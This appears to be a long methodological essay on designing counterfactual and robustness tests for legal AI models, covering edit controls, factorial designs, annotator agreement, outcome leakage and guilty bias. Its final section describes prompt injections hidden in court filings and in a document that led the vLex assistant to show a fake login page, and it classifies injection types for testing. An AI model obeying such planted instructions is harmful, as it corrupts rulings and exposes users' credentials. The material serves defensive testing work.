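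The program makes it easy to produce many should-not-change edits. Servantez and colleagues used two kinds. The first kind adds irrelevant facts. For example, a debtor from Wisconsin spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which doesn't change where she legally lives. Another example is a savings account in the debtor's name that really belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. The second kind adds opinions about an asset or an exemption, which have no legal force. One set of cases adds facts, a second adds opinions and a third adds both, and each set has a baseline with neither.

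The experiment covered 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and a series of tasks. The first task is to work out which states' exemptions the debtor can use, and the last is to produce the best complete plan for protecting the property. On every task but the last, the three strongest models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did as well, or nearly as well, with the irrelevant material as without it. On the complete plan, all the reasoning models did substantially worse when the material was added, and irrelevant facts did more harm than opinions. Several models improved slightly on the easier tasks when the extra text contained only facts.

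The added statements were identical across the tasks, so they can't have caused the difference. An irrelevant detail, such as a boating course, can change a model's answer to a hard question even if it doesn't change the answer to a simple one. A builder therefore can't assume that a model that is stable on charges is also stable on sentencing.

The baseline contains no extra statements, so the cases with irrelevant facts are longer. Some of the decline may come from the added length rather than from anything misleading about the boating course. Separating the two effects would require adding harmless text of the same length to the baseline.

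### With a language model

A language model can edit a real document while keeping the document's style, which neither a template nor a program does well. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used language models to add faults to commercial contracts, such as a missing clause or a term that conflicts with a statute. The models produced over 7,500 edited contracts, more than a team of lawyers could produce by hand at a reasonable cost.

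It is hard to know whether each edit did what it should. A Gemini model checked the edits and discarded those it didn't rate as strong contradictions. Three experts in language processing then reviewed part of the set and accepted 98.58% of what they saw. This suggests that few edits failed in obvious ways, but the reviewers were not lawyers. A legal expert confirmed only that the categories of fault were realistic.

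Filtering with a model also changes what the test measures. The filter removed any fault too subtle for the Gemini checker to detect. Two of the four models that Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested were also Gemini models, and the remaining faults may be easier for those two to detect than for the other two. The contracts also have the problem of bundled edits, with an average of 2.73 per file in one source collection and 3.96 in the other.

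It would be better to divide the work as the bankruptcy program does, using the model to suggest wording but not to determine the answer. For a criminal case, the builder would first specify the legal change and the new gold label, then ask a model for several wordings of the change, and have a lawyer reject any that alter something else.

### Changing the law instead of the facts

All these edits change the facts of the case but not the law. A model that correctly convicts the phone thief might be relying on the theft provision in the prompt or on what it learned in training, and only editing the provision can show which.

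Tests of this kind are rare. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, includes an audit of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their gold answers, but only nine record the statute's version, and none grades a model on the version.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests judgment prediction under 31 types of statutory revision. Courts have not yet decided cases under the revised laws, so there are no decisions to use as labels. The test therefore uses *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether two outputs stand in the right relation to each other. If a revision removes an offence, for example, the model should no longer predict guilt. Five leading models showed significant limitations in how they responded to the revisions. Any model that sees only the facts of the case will inevitably fail some of these tests, because it is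 not given the new law.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* does give the tested model the law. GPT-5.5 rewrote real environmental provisions, for example by changing a condition for a penalty or the range of a fine. The tested model first answers the case with the original provision. It then gets the same case with the altered provision, in the same conversation, and is not told to compare them.

In one example, a group dumps at least 300 cubic metres of wastewater into an abandoned fishpond. This is the group's first violation, the harm is minor, and they clean up the wastewater. Under the original provision the authority *may* decide not to punish them, but under the altered one it *must* impose a lighter punishment.

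The benchmark's five best models scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on this task. The highest score came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model much smaller than GPT-5.5, which scored 76.9. These scores don't show how often models fall back on memorised law, because a model can fail for other reasons. It fails if it misapplies the *original* provision, in which case the judge doesn't look at its second answer. It may also repeat its first answer, which is still in the conversation, to be consistent rather than because it remembers a statute. In the fishpond case, a fine is lawful under both versions, so a model that recommends one twice may have read both provisions correctly.

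Putting each version in a fresh conversation and altering the law in both directions would isolate memory better. For example, the real threshold for theft is between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan, depending on the province. The prompt could give a false threshold, higher in some versions and lower in others, and say that it governs the case. Without that instruction, a model that detects the discrepancy and applies the real law has arguably done the right thing.

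| Threshold in the prompt | Value of the phone | A model that reads the prompt | A model that uses the real threshold | A model that ignores thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | No offence | Theft | Theft |
| 300 yuan | 400 yuan | Theft | No offence | Theft |

Together, the two rows distinguish each kind of model by its pattern of answers, but neither row is enough alone. In the first, a model that has memorized the real threshold gives the same answer as one that ignores value, and the second row separates them.

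### A procedure for writing the edits

Each edited case should contain only one edit by default. A builder who wants to test intermediaries, benefits and surrenders would need three edited versions of the same bribery case. This requires more answers from the model than a single version with all three edits, but each failure then has only one possible cause in the text.

Each should-change edit also needs a *control edit*, an irrelevant change of the same length in the same place. For "armed with a knife", the control might be "carrying a newspaper". Models sometimes change their answers merely because the text has changed, and without a control this looks like sensitivity to the law. Let *c<sub>knife</sub>* be the share of base cases in which the answer changes after the builder adds the knife, and *c<sub>paper</sub>* the share in which it changes after the newspaper. The part that belongs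 to the knife is

*c<sub>knife</sub> − c<sub>paper</sub>*

If the answer changes in 60% of cases with the knife and 25% with the newspaper, the knife accounts for 35 points. (That the answer changed doesn't mean it changed to robbery, which is a matter for the scoring.)

The baton cases in An and colleagues' study happen to work somewhat like a control. The baton phrase is about as long as the knife phrase, but BERT stopped predicting the original charge in only 12% of the baton cases, compared with 85.5% of the knife cases. Adding a phrase can therefore hardly explain the knife result by itself. A baton is legally relevant, though, so a planned control that adds an irrelevant object, such as a newspaper, is better.

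The control should match the edit in length and be about as common in court records, because an unusual phrase may change a model's output regardless of its meaning. If the edit deletes a sentence, the control should delete one of similar length that doesn't bear on any element of the offense. Someone also has to check that the control is legally irrelevant. An umbrella, for example, is a poor control for a knife if the defendant might have hit someone with it.

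Edits should also run in both directions. An and colleagues turn forcible seizures into robberies but never robberies into forcible seizures. A model that tends to predict robbery, for whatever reason, scores higher as a result. If the builder also starts from real robbery cases and removes the weapon, the same tendency lowers the model's score. A real robbery record also contains many phrases associated with robbery, so the model has to reject that charge despite them.

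The reverse edit needs more care than the forward one. If the robber held the knife to the victim's throat, removing it may still leave a threat, which is enough for robbery. The builder should start only from cases where carrying the weapon is the sole reason for the robbery charge. Replacing the knife with the newspaper is also better than deleting it, which would leave it unclear whether the defendant was armed.

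Combinations are worth testing once the single edits are done, because facts can interact in law. The phone thief shows how. Since the value of the goods doesn't matter if he carries a weapon to steal, the correct charges are:

| | Unarmed | Carrying a knife for the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Phone worth 5,000 yuan | Theft | Theft |
| Phone worth 400 yuan | No offence | Theft |

If the original case is the unarmed thief with the 5,000-yuan phone, adding only the knife is a should-not-change edit. Lowering only the phone's value is a should-change edit, and the answer becomes "no offence". Someone who added up these two effects would also label the last case, which has both edits, "no offence". That label would be wrong, because the knife makes him guilty even though the value is low.

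A table like this, with every combination of the chosen edits, is a *factorial design*. Unlike a bundle, it includes the versions with each edit alone, so the builder can tell what each one does and whether the combination adds a difficulty of its own. Let *a<sub>0</sub>* be the model's accuracy on the base cases, *a<sub>K</sub>* its accuracy with only the knife, *a<sub>V</sub>* with only the lower value, and *a<sub>KV</sub>* with both. The *interaction* is

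*(a<sub>KV</sub> − a<sub>V</sub>) − (a<sub>K</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>)*

The interaction is the effect of the knife at the lower value minus its effect at the higher value. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the base cases, 80% with the knife added, 85% with the value lowered and 55% with both edits. Adding the knife lowers accuracy by 10 points at the higher value and by 30 at the lower, so the interaction is −20 points. This extra 20-point drop measures the difficulty of combining the two rules, which neither edit alone would have revealed.

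The bankruptcy results suggest that such effects can be large. When Servantez and colleagues raised the number of assets from two to eight and held everything else constant, GPT-5's score on the complete plan fell by only 0.034. The score fell from 0.933 to 0.404 between their basic and advanced cases, which differ in assets, address histories and states. They conclude that the number of assets alone can't explain the drop and that the difficulties interact. Comparing the basic and advanced cases can't show which difficulties interact, because several things change at once.

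Testing every combination of edits doubles the number of versions with each new edit. Three edits need eight versions of every base case, and five need 32. If that is too many, a builder can test only the base case, each edit alone and each pair of edits, which comes to 16 versions for five edits. Every version needs a gold label worked out from its own facts.

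## Checking the edited cases for legal errors and shortcuts

Even if the builder of a pair chooses the right edit, the finished text may not legally support its gold label, or it may contain a shortcut. A lawyer can catch most legal errors by reading the pair. Shortcuts are harder to catch this way, because a phrase that looks harmless in one case becomes a shortcut if it appears in thousands of cases with the same label.

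Wang and colleagues have published the fullest procedure for dealing with both problems. They used it to build CAIL-MC, their dataset for studying guilty bias. Its main part has 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the facts of the base case establish a named charge, and one condition is changed in the edited case so that the facts no longer establish it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report no legal review of their 8,000 pairs.

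### From court record to finished pair

Wang and colleagues started with CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal judgments. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 20,055 candidate cases. Suppose one of them concerns a man who punches another in a bar and breaks his jaw.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first cleans the record. It removes lists of evidence, procedural history, the sentence and any words that reveal the outcome, but keeps the people, the conduct, the harm and every act that could establish the charge by itself. It also lists the facts that no later edit may contradict, such as a stated age or the number of offences.

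The model then plans the edit by scoring six ways to defeat the charge from 0 to 3 for how naturally each would fit the case: negating one element of the offence, self-defence, necessity, mental incapacity, being too young, and an unavoidable mistake about what the law forbids. Negating an element is usually easiest, so always taking the easiest option would produce few defences. The procedure therefore tries the other five first and favours those that the dataset still lacks. In the final set, 35.7% of pairs negate an element, 17.8% add self-defence or necessity, and 46.5% use one of the other three, which concern the defendant's responsibility. These proportions result from the procedure and don't reflect how often such defences succeed in court.

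For the bar fight, the plan might be to add self-defence. The model writes a version in which the other man is swinging a chair at the defendant, who punches him to stop the attack. The rest of the case should stay the same, and the text may not state that the defendant is innocent.

Next, the same model reviews the result on eleven points. Five concern the law: whether the edit follows the plan, meets the conditions of the defence, covers every criminal act, comes at the right time, and avoids introducing a second defence. Four concern the facts: whether the other material facts are intact, the story is free of contradictions, the listed facts still hold, and the new events are plausible. The last two concern the wording, which must not reveal the verdict or read like a stock phrase added at the end. If a case fails, the model rewrites it up to twice. If a defence still doesn't work, the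 model tries negating an element instead. 12,564 pairs passed this stage.

Eight master's students in criminal law then read the pairs. Two students independently marked each pair "retain" or "discard" and gave a reason for every discard. They disagreed on 1,492 pairs, and a law professor with 13 years' experience in criminal law settled those. The review removed 1,086 pairs and left 11,478.

The review behind *Beyond Guilt* was lighter. Zhang and colleagues had a model check its own edits for logic and common sense, and five annotators then inspected random samples of 20% over five rounds. They found, for example, that the model had treated a fracture as a minor injury. A more serious error is in their rules, which count a defendant as innocent if he is deaf, mute or blind. Article 19 of the criminal code only lets a court reduce or waive the punishment of someone who is blind, or both deaf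 and mute, so he is still guilty. More sampling wouldn't reveal this error if the annotators applied the same rule. CAIL-MC doesn't use these disabilities as a ground for innocence.

### Errors to look for

The instructions to the students and the automatic reviewer describe several kinds of bad edit. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A second criminal act remains | A man steals two phones, each worth 5,000 yuan, on different days. The edit has him mistake the first one for his own. | The second theft still establishes the charge. |
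| The defence comes too late | The victim attacks with a chair after the defendant has broken his jaw. | Self-defence can't justify a punch that came before the attack. |
| The facts contradict each other | The edit makes a thief 15, but the record still gives his age as 34. | The case has no single correct answer. |
| The edit mixes two doctrines | The man in the bar acts in self-defence and is also severely psychotic. | The charge fails, but nobody can tell which fact the model used. |
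| The wording leaks the verdict | "He acted lawfully and bears no criminal responsibility." | The model can copy the answer. |

Reviewers can easily miss mixed doctrines and leaked verdicts because the gold label is still correct. They can also easily miss a second criminal act because the edit may be sound for the act it describes. To catch it, they have to check the rest of the record for anything else that supports the charge.

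It helps to record these errors separately. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applies similar edits to scientific papers and had reviewers judge each one. They found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's reasoning as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal. CAIL-MC's published counts give only the final decisions, so a builder can't tell which error is most common.

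The students also knew the intended answer, because they saw both versions of each case alongside the charge and the planned defence. This made it easier to check whether the edit followed the plan, but it could lead them to accept a label they might not have reached themselves. A dataset builder could give a third lawyer a sample of cases, unpaired and unlabelled, and ask whether the facts establish the charge.

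### How much the reviewers agreed

The students gave the same decision on 11,072 of the 12,564 pairs, or 88%. That sounds high, but most of the pairs were good. Two people who each kept 90% of the pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)*

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues don't report kappa or the number of pairs that both students discarded, but their totals limit what kappa can be. The table shows the two extremes, assuming that both students discarded equally often.

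| | Professor kept every disputed pair | Professor made all the discards |
|---|---|---|
| Both students kept | 9,986 | 11,072 |
| Both students discarded | 1,086 | 0 |
| Students disagreed | 1,492 | 1,492 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 75% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

So the 88% is compatible with moderate agreement about which pairs are bad, or with none. If one student discarded far more than the other, kappa could reach 0.54. For comparison, in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two legally trained annotators decided whether French court decisions implicitly applied an article. They agreed on only 66.6% of the examples, but kappa was 0.33 because the two answers were about equally common.

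Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case passes. In a smaller set that Wang and colleagues built for a second test, two reviewers agreed on 194 of 200 cases and the professor discarded none. This means the reviewers never both wanted to discard the same case, so kappa is zero or slightly below zero despite 97% agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends using Gwet's AC1 instead when one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports AC1 for three legal analysts who checked deliberately corrupted citations.

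AC1 would not help much here. In the table it is slightly higher in the second column, even though the students never both discarded the same pair there. It is more useful to report how often a pair discarded by one student was also discarded by the other, which was at most 59% of the time. A builder should publish all four counts (both keep, both discard, and each student discarding alone) so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

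Even so, Wang and colleagues disclose more than usual. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal texts use a single annotator or don't report annotator agreement. Should-not-change edits may not be easier to review. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators who judged whether a reworded sentence kept its legal meaning agreed only 25.96% of the time.

### What the review could miss

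The professor saw only the disputed pairs, so an error that both students missed stayed in the dataset. Sending the professor a random sample of the pairs the students agreed to keep would show how common such errors are.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleaned the records, planned and wrote the edits, and reviewed them. If it gets a defence wrong when writing an edit, it may make the same error in review and approve the edit. The students and professor removed 8.6% of the pairs that had passed its review, so the automatic check isn't enough by itself. A different model reviewing the edits would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

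The procedure also selects for cases that are easy to edit. Only 57% of the 20,055 candidates ended up in the dataset, because Wang and colleagues dropped a case if they couldn't defeat the charge without changing the case's core facts. A long series of frauds is harder to edit than a single punch, since the defence has to cover every fraud. Scores on CAIL-MC may therefore be weak evidence of how well models handle such cases. Publishing the rejected cases, sorted by charge and reason for rejection, would show what is missing, and lawyers could edit some of them by hand.

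### Clues in the court's wording

Judges write up the facts after deciding a case, and the decision can influence the wording. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied this *outcome leakage* in 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. Their models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The language model that wrote the summaries was told to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found revealing language in 25.6% of the test claims.

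They also had a language model pick 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A simple classifier that used only these phrases scored 56.07 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each possible outcome equal weight. The same kind of classifier scored 62.27 with its full vocabulary of 5,000 phrases, and law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51.

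Some of the 200 phrases are doubtful, though. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" is part of the name of a type of claim, so it may predict success because claims of that type often succeed. Two human reviewers agreed on 73% of a sample of 30 phrases, and the language model agreed with one of them, a law professor, on only 53%. When Watson and colleagues removed all 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, its score fell only to 61.62. The remaining text therefore contains either real information about the claims or clues that the list missed.

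Before deleting a suspicious phrase, a test builder should count how often it appears under each label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found a stock phrase about remand in 96% of its legal cases, but the phrase was equally common in won and lost cases, and deleting all such language made almost no difference. Tone is harder to remove. A classifier given only how the text framed the facts did best on trial findings, which judges write after the decision, and much worse on complaints, which plaintiffs write beforehand. Paired cases reduce this problem because both versions come from the same record and largely share its tone, so the remaining clues are mostly in the edit.

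### A near-perfect score

CAIL-MC itself shows how much those clues can matter. Wang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The *false-guilty rate* is the share of unsupported cases in which the model finds the charge established, and the *false-non-guilty rate* is the share of supported cases in which it doesn't:

*FGR = P(model answers "established" | gold label is "not established")*

*FNR = P(model answers "not established" | gold label is "established")*

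"Guilty" here refers only to the named charge. A man who snatches a bag while carrying a knife counts as not guilty if the question is about ordinary theft. The two rates together don't show whether both errors occur in the same pair, so a test also needs pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 9,181 pairs, meaning that they trained it further on both versions of each case and the correct answers. On 1,150 new pairs it reached a macro-F1 of 98.87%. They then gave it a second test, in which the edits remove evidence and don't add a defence. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different language model, made four versions of each case, and reviewers trained in criminal law checked them. For a simple theft, they might look like this:

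| Condition | Text | Theft established? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | On a rainy Tuesday, Li took goods worth 5,000 yuan from a shop counter, hid them in a bag and left without paying. | Yes |
| Partial-sufficient | Li took goods worth 5,000 yuan from a shop counter, hid them in a bag and left without paying. | Yes |
| Partial-insufficient | On a rainy Tuesday, Li took goods from a shop counter, hid them in a bag and left without paying. | No, because the value is missing |
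| Allegation-only | Li faces an accusation of theft. | No |

Without the partial-sufficient version, every shortened text would fail to support the charge, and a model could pass by rejecting the charge whenever the description was short. The generation instructions therefore call for the two partial versions to be as close as possible in length and in the amount of text removed. Legal correctness takes priority, so the match isn't exact.

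The test used 70 cases from LeCaRD and 200 from Criminal-S, two other collections of Chinese criminal cases. The fine-tuned model got about half the answers right, the same as a model would get by always convicting. The table also includes PROSE, Wang and colleagues' targeted correction for guilty bias. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Matched pairs, macro-F1 | LeCaRD, FGR | LeCaRD, FNR | Criminal-S, FGR | Criminal-S, FNR |
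|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.58 | 85.00 | 3.57 | 63.00 | 3.25 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.87 | 94.29 | 6.43 | 96.50 | 1.50 |
| PROSE | 91.48 | 45.71 | 13.57 | 49.50 | 13.75 |

Fine-tuning made the model almost perfect on the pairs but worse at rejecting unsupported charges. The new collections might explain some of this, so Wang and colleagues also removed evidence from the supported cases in the CAIL-MC test set. The fine-tuned model found the charge established in 99.0% of the complete cases and in 100% of those with only an accusation. Raising the cutoff for conviction didn't help, because when the model convicted on only 12.5% of the bare accusations, it also convicted on only 18.7% of the complete cases.

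The result is probably due to how the pairs were built. In training, an unsupported case usually contained a fact that cleared the defendant, such as an attack by the victim. A model could do very well by convicting unless it found such a fact, but it would then also convict on a bare accusation. Wang and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with a shortcut, and this caution seems right. The model may have learned a good deal about self-defence without learning that a conviction needs evidence. It may also have learned stock phrases. For example, the instructions require every mental-incapacity edit to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation, so those words alone could often reveal the answer.

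Jeong and Lee found a similar drop in a model fine-tuned on the artificial acquittals from *Beyond Guilt*. Its FGR was 9.29% on artificial cases of the same kind but 82.93% on real acquittals. They attribute the drop to artificial cues, but the real cases are Korean, so the law and the language changed too. An untuned Qwen model's FGR also rose, from 53.21% to 84.49%, which suggests that part of the drop comes from the real cases being harder.

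PROSE changes the model more selectively. It compares the model's internal activity on the two versions of correctly answered pairs to find changes that move the answer on an unsupported case towards "not established". It weakens the part of each change that would also affect supported cases, then makes a small, permanent adjustment to the model's weights. In 76.34% of the test pairs where the original model had convicted both times, PROSE corrected the unsupported case and kept the supported conviction.

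PROSE's results on the second test were more mixed. On LeCaRD, it cut the FGR by 39 points and raised the FNR by 10, a clear gain. On Criminal-S, it cut the FGR by 13.5 points and raised the FNR by 10.5, so it mostly exchanged one error for the other. PROSE responds to evidence much better than the fine-tuned model. In the CAIL-MC test that removes evidence, it convicted on 10.3% of bare accusations and 86.1% of complete cases.

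### Checks a builder can run

One quick check is to train a simple classifier on only the sentences that differ between the two versions. If it predicts the gold label nearly as well as a model given the whole case, the rest of the case contributes little to the test. The classifier will always have some success, since "he was 15" is a good legal reason to reject a theft charge. Adding cases where the same sentence has a different effect makes this shortcut less reliable. A 15-year-old can be guilty of robbery under Article 17, so a classifier given only his age can't get both the theft and robbery cases right. Likewise, some psychiatric evaluations should find the defendant fully responsible. Using two wordings for each fact, as An and colleagues did, makes it even harder for a model to rely on a stock phrase.

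The same classifier can be trained on length alone, or on the number of digits. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, classifiers trained on such features scored at most 0.556, where guessing scores 0.5. The paper's legal analysis also includes a test with shuffled labels, which should bring any classifier down to 0.5. A higher score would point to a fault in the experiment.

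All versions of a case should be in the same split, either training or test. Otherwise a model could recognise a case it has already seen. Wang and colleagues followed this rule, but it didn't prevent the near-perfect score, because the same kinds of edit appeared in both splits. A stricter rule also keeps one kind of edit out of training. For instance, a builder could train a model on every defence except necessity and test it on necessity.

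Builders should also reserve some recent or unpublished judgments for testing, to reduce the risk of memorisation. Many judgments are public, and Watson and colleagues warn that a language model may have memorised a case's outcome during its original training. A lower score on the reserved cases doesn't prove memorisation, though, because recent cases may also differ from older ones. In the court data with the remand phrase, for example, the share of cases that plaintiffs won had fallen from 22% to 10% since the 1980s.

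Finally, a second language model can write a few hundred pairs from the same legal plans, with the same human review. If a fine-tuned model scores 99% on the first generator's pairs and 80% on the second's, much of its success probably depends on how the first generator writes. Similar scores would be less conclusive, since two generators following the same instructions may both mention a psychiatric evaluation in every case of mental incapacity. Edits written by lawyers without those instructions would test whether the model relies on such shared details.

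## Building prompt-injection tests for legal inputs

Unlike adding a knife to a case or rewriting a provision, a prompt injection changes neither the facts nor the law, so the correct answer stays the same. In November 2025, a Louisiana appeals judge wondered whether litigants would try prompt injections on the AI tools that courts had begun to use, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. By August 2026, courts in Brazil and Connecticut had punished people for doing so.

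### Three incidents

Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with extra text in tiny white letters. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it, as Koebler reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). No model at the court read it, because the court doesn't use AI to process filings. Someone there noticed unusual white space on the page. Judge Walter Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy, and on 6 August he ordered Elliott to file on paper from then on. According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, Spader used AI tools while preparing that decision but checked their output himself.

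The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that 404 Media, which published Koebler's article, later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against it. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith. That may be a fair comment on a litigant, but in a criminal test it would be an error if it affected the verdict, because an inserted instruction to acquit is not evidence of the defendant's guilt. A test therefore has to look for changes both towards and away from the instructed outcome.

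In the first case, on 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers about 84,250 reais, 10% of the amount they were claiming, for hiding white text in their petition. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the text instructed any AI to write only a superficial defence and not to challenge the documents. The most likely target was therefore the employer's lawyers, although the court's own system could also have read the text. The employer never filed a defence, so the text had no effect on its side.

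Accounts differ on how the court found the passage. Mondaq and Marques's *Prompt injection* both credit Galileu, an AI system that helps Brazil's labour courts draft rulings, and Mondaq adds that Galileu stopped the passage before the model processed it. Sagin, who heads the AI committee of a state bar association, writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document and exposed the text by changing its colour. He adds that Brazilian courts rely mostly on human review, not filters. If Mondaq is right, the screening worked, but nobody learned how the model would have responded.

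Only the third incident involved a model that processed the text and did harm. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text disguised as a witness quotation in a document. They then asked Vincent, the AI assistant on the legal research platform vLex, for the document's direct quotations. Mondaq reports that Vincent reproduced the attackers' web address and that a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat. Anything a user typed there would have gone to the attackers. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

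Most legal injection tests insert a demand for an outcome, as the Connecticut filing did, and then check the outcome. The Brazilian text was meant to produce poor work, and the vLex text was meant to obtain a password. A test that scores only charges or verdicts would miss both kinds of attack.

### What the inserted text pretends to be

Four families of injection appear in Chen and colleagues' test, and they differ in what the text pretends to be:

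- *Fabricated authority* pretends to be law. It cites a ruling, an interpretation or an article that doesn't exist or doesn't apply in the way the text claims.
- *Verdict forcing* pretends to be an order about the outcome. It tells the model which charge or verdict to give.
- *Role hijacking* pretends to be a new assignment. It tells the model to stop judging the case neutrally and to act as, say, one party's advocate.
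- *Format mimicking* pretends to be part of the surrounding structure, such as a finished answer or a message from the system's operator. The model may then treat the attacker's words as settled, or as coming from somebody else.

Chen and colleagues class fabricated authority as an attack on the legal rule and the other three as attacks on the conclusion. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of attack need different remedies. Checking citations against a database can expose an invented ruling, but it does not counter an instruction to acquit. LexGuard looks up each proposed article in its own store of formalised statutes, so an invented article should have no match. This lookup gives less protection if the inserted text leads one of the agents to report a false fact, because the solver takes its facts from the agents.

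Each injected text should belong to only one family. An invented ruling that ends with a demand for acquittal belongs to two, and if the model acquits, the tester can't tell whether the ruling or the demand caused it. Bundling several edits in one case creates the same problem. None of the four families covers text disguised as evidence, such as the fake witness quotation.

### Instructions, false law and opinions

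Tests often mix three kinds of text that need different justifications for keeping the gold label fixed. Take again the man who steals a phone worth 5,000 yuan:

| Inserted text | In the phone case | The gold label stays "theft" if |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | An order to answer "no offence" | The person who wrote it has no right to direct the model |
| A false statement of law | A claim that a new interpretation has raised the threshold for theft to 6,000 yuan | The model can tell that the claim is false or comes from an untrusted source |
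| An opinion about the case | A remark that a judge considers this fraud | The task is to apply the law to the facts, whatever other people think |

Instructions are the easiest injections to build tests with, because an order to acquit is neither a fact about the theft nor a rule about theft. But the model has to be able to tell who wrote the order. If a test puts the question, the facts and the injection into one undivided message, an order to answer "no offence" could have come from the person asking the question.

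False statements of law are much harder, because the law does change. Chinese authorities raised the threshold for theft in 2013 and for bribery in 2016. A model has only the law in its training data and whatever it can look up, and if it rejected every interpretation not found there, it would also reject real ones that were too new to appear. When the prompt itself sets the threshold at 6,000 yuan, as in the test for memorised law, the correct answer is "no offence". So the same sentence can be a should-change edit or a should-not-change edit, depending on who is speaking.

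So the test has to state which text is law, which is evidence and which is untrusted. One way is to divide the prompt into three labelled parts: the governing law, the facts as the court found them, and the parties' submissions. The prompt then says that submissions may contain errors and cannot change the other two parts or give the model orders. With that in place, the builder can put the false threshold in two different parts:

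| Where the 6,000-yuan threshold appears | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| In the governing law | No offence |
| In the thief's submission | Theft |

A model fails the first version if it never updates its answer, and the second if it treats everything in the input as true. Format mimicking needs its own set of cases because it makes a submission look like part of the governing law.

A petition can cite false authorities even when there is no attacker. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, distinguishes deliberate hidden commands from rulings that a lawyer's AI tool invented and the lawyer failed to check. According to the note, most court decisions on misuse of AI so far concern such carelessness. The difference matters for punishing the lawyer, but a model reading the petition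 receives the same nonexistent ruling whether the lawyer included it deliberately or carelessly.

The builder has to check what each opinion is about. A psychiatrist's view that the defendant couldn't understand what he was doing is evidence about his mental state and can change the verdict, but a psychiatrist's view that the charge should be fraud is not evidence of anything in the case.

Text that looks like an instruction can also be evidence. Suppose the thief had sent a friend a message telling him to distract the shop assistant. That message bears on whether the friend is an accomplice. A model that discards every command in a case file would lose that fact, so a few such cases belong in the test. Similarly, a filter that blocked any document containing the hidden text from the Brazilian case would also block the judgment, because the judgment reproduces that text, including its typing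 error.

### J&H, the forerunner

The most detailed early test is J&H, which Hu and colleagues published in 2025 using models that are now old. They turned each of 3,323 cases from LEVEN, a collection of Chinese legal documents, and 15,806 from CAIL2018 into a question with four possible charges. The three wrong choices came from lists of charges that ten law graduate students had marked as ones lawyers tend to confuse.

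The attacks follow the steps of a legal syllogism, in which a judge takes a rule, applies it to the facts and draws a conclusion:

- *Attacks on the rule* add the articles for a wrong charge as reference material, or reword the question to ask whether the defendant committed that wrong charge "or other crime".
- *Attacks on the facts* replace words with synonyms, add the elements of a wrong charge, or add a sentence of scenery.
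- *Attacks on the conclusion* report that a pupil, a layperson, a law student, a lawyer or a judge thinks the defendant committed a wrong charge, or that he had committed it in the past.

The table gives the models' accuracy on LEVEN, in percent, for some of these attacks. Farui is a legal model, and the others are general. Hu and colleagues report similar results on CAIL.

| Added text | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Farui |
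|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 84.9 |
| A stormy day | 77.5 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
| Articles for a wrong charge | 72.8 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Statutory elements of a wrong charge | 53.4 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 43.0 | 74.6 |
| A pupil's opinion | 71.1 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 42.3 | 74.3 |
| A judge's opinion | 62.7 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 55.5 |

The sentence about the stormy day is a control. It comes at the end of the facts, as the opinions do, and has almost no effect, so an extra sentence there does little harm by itself.

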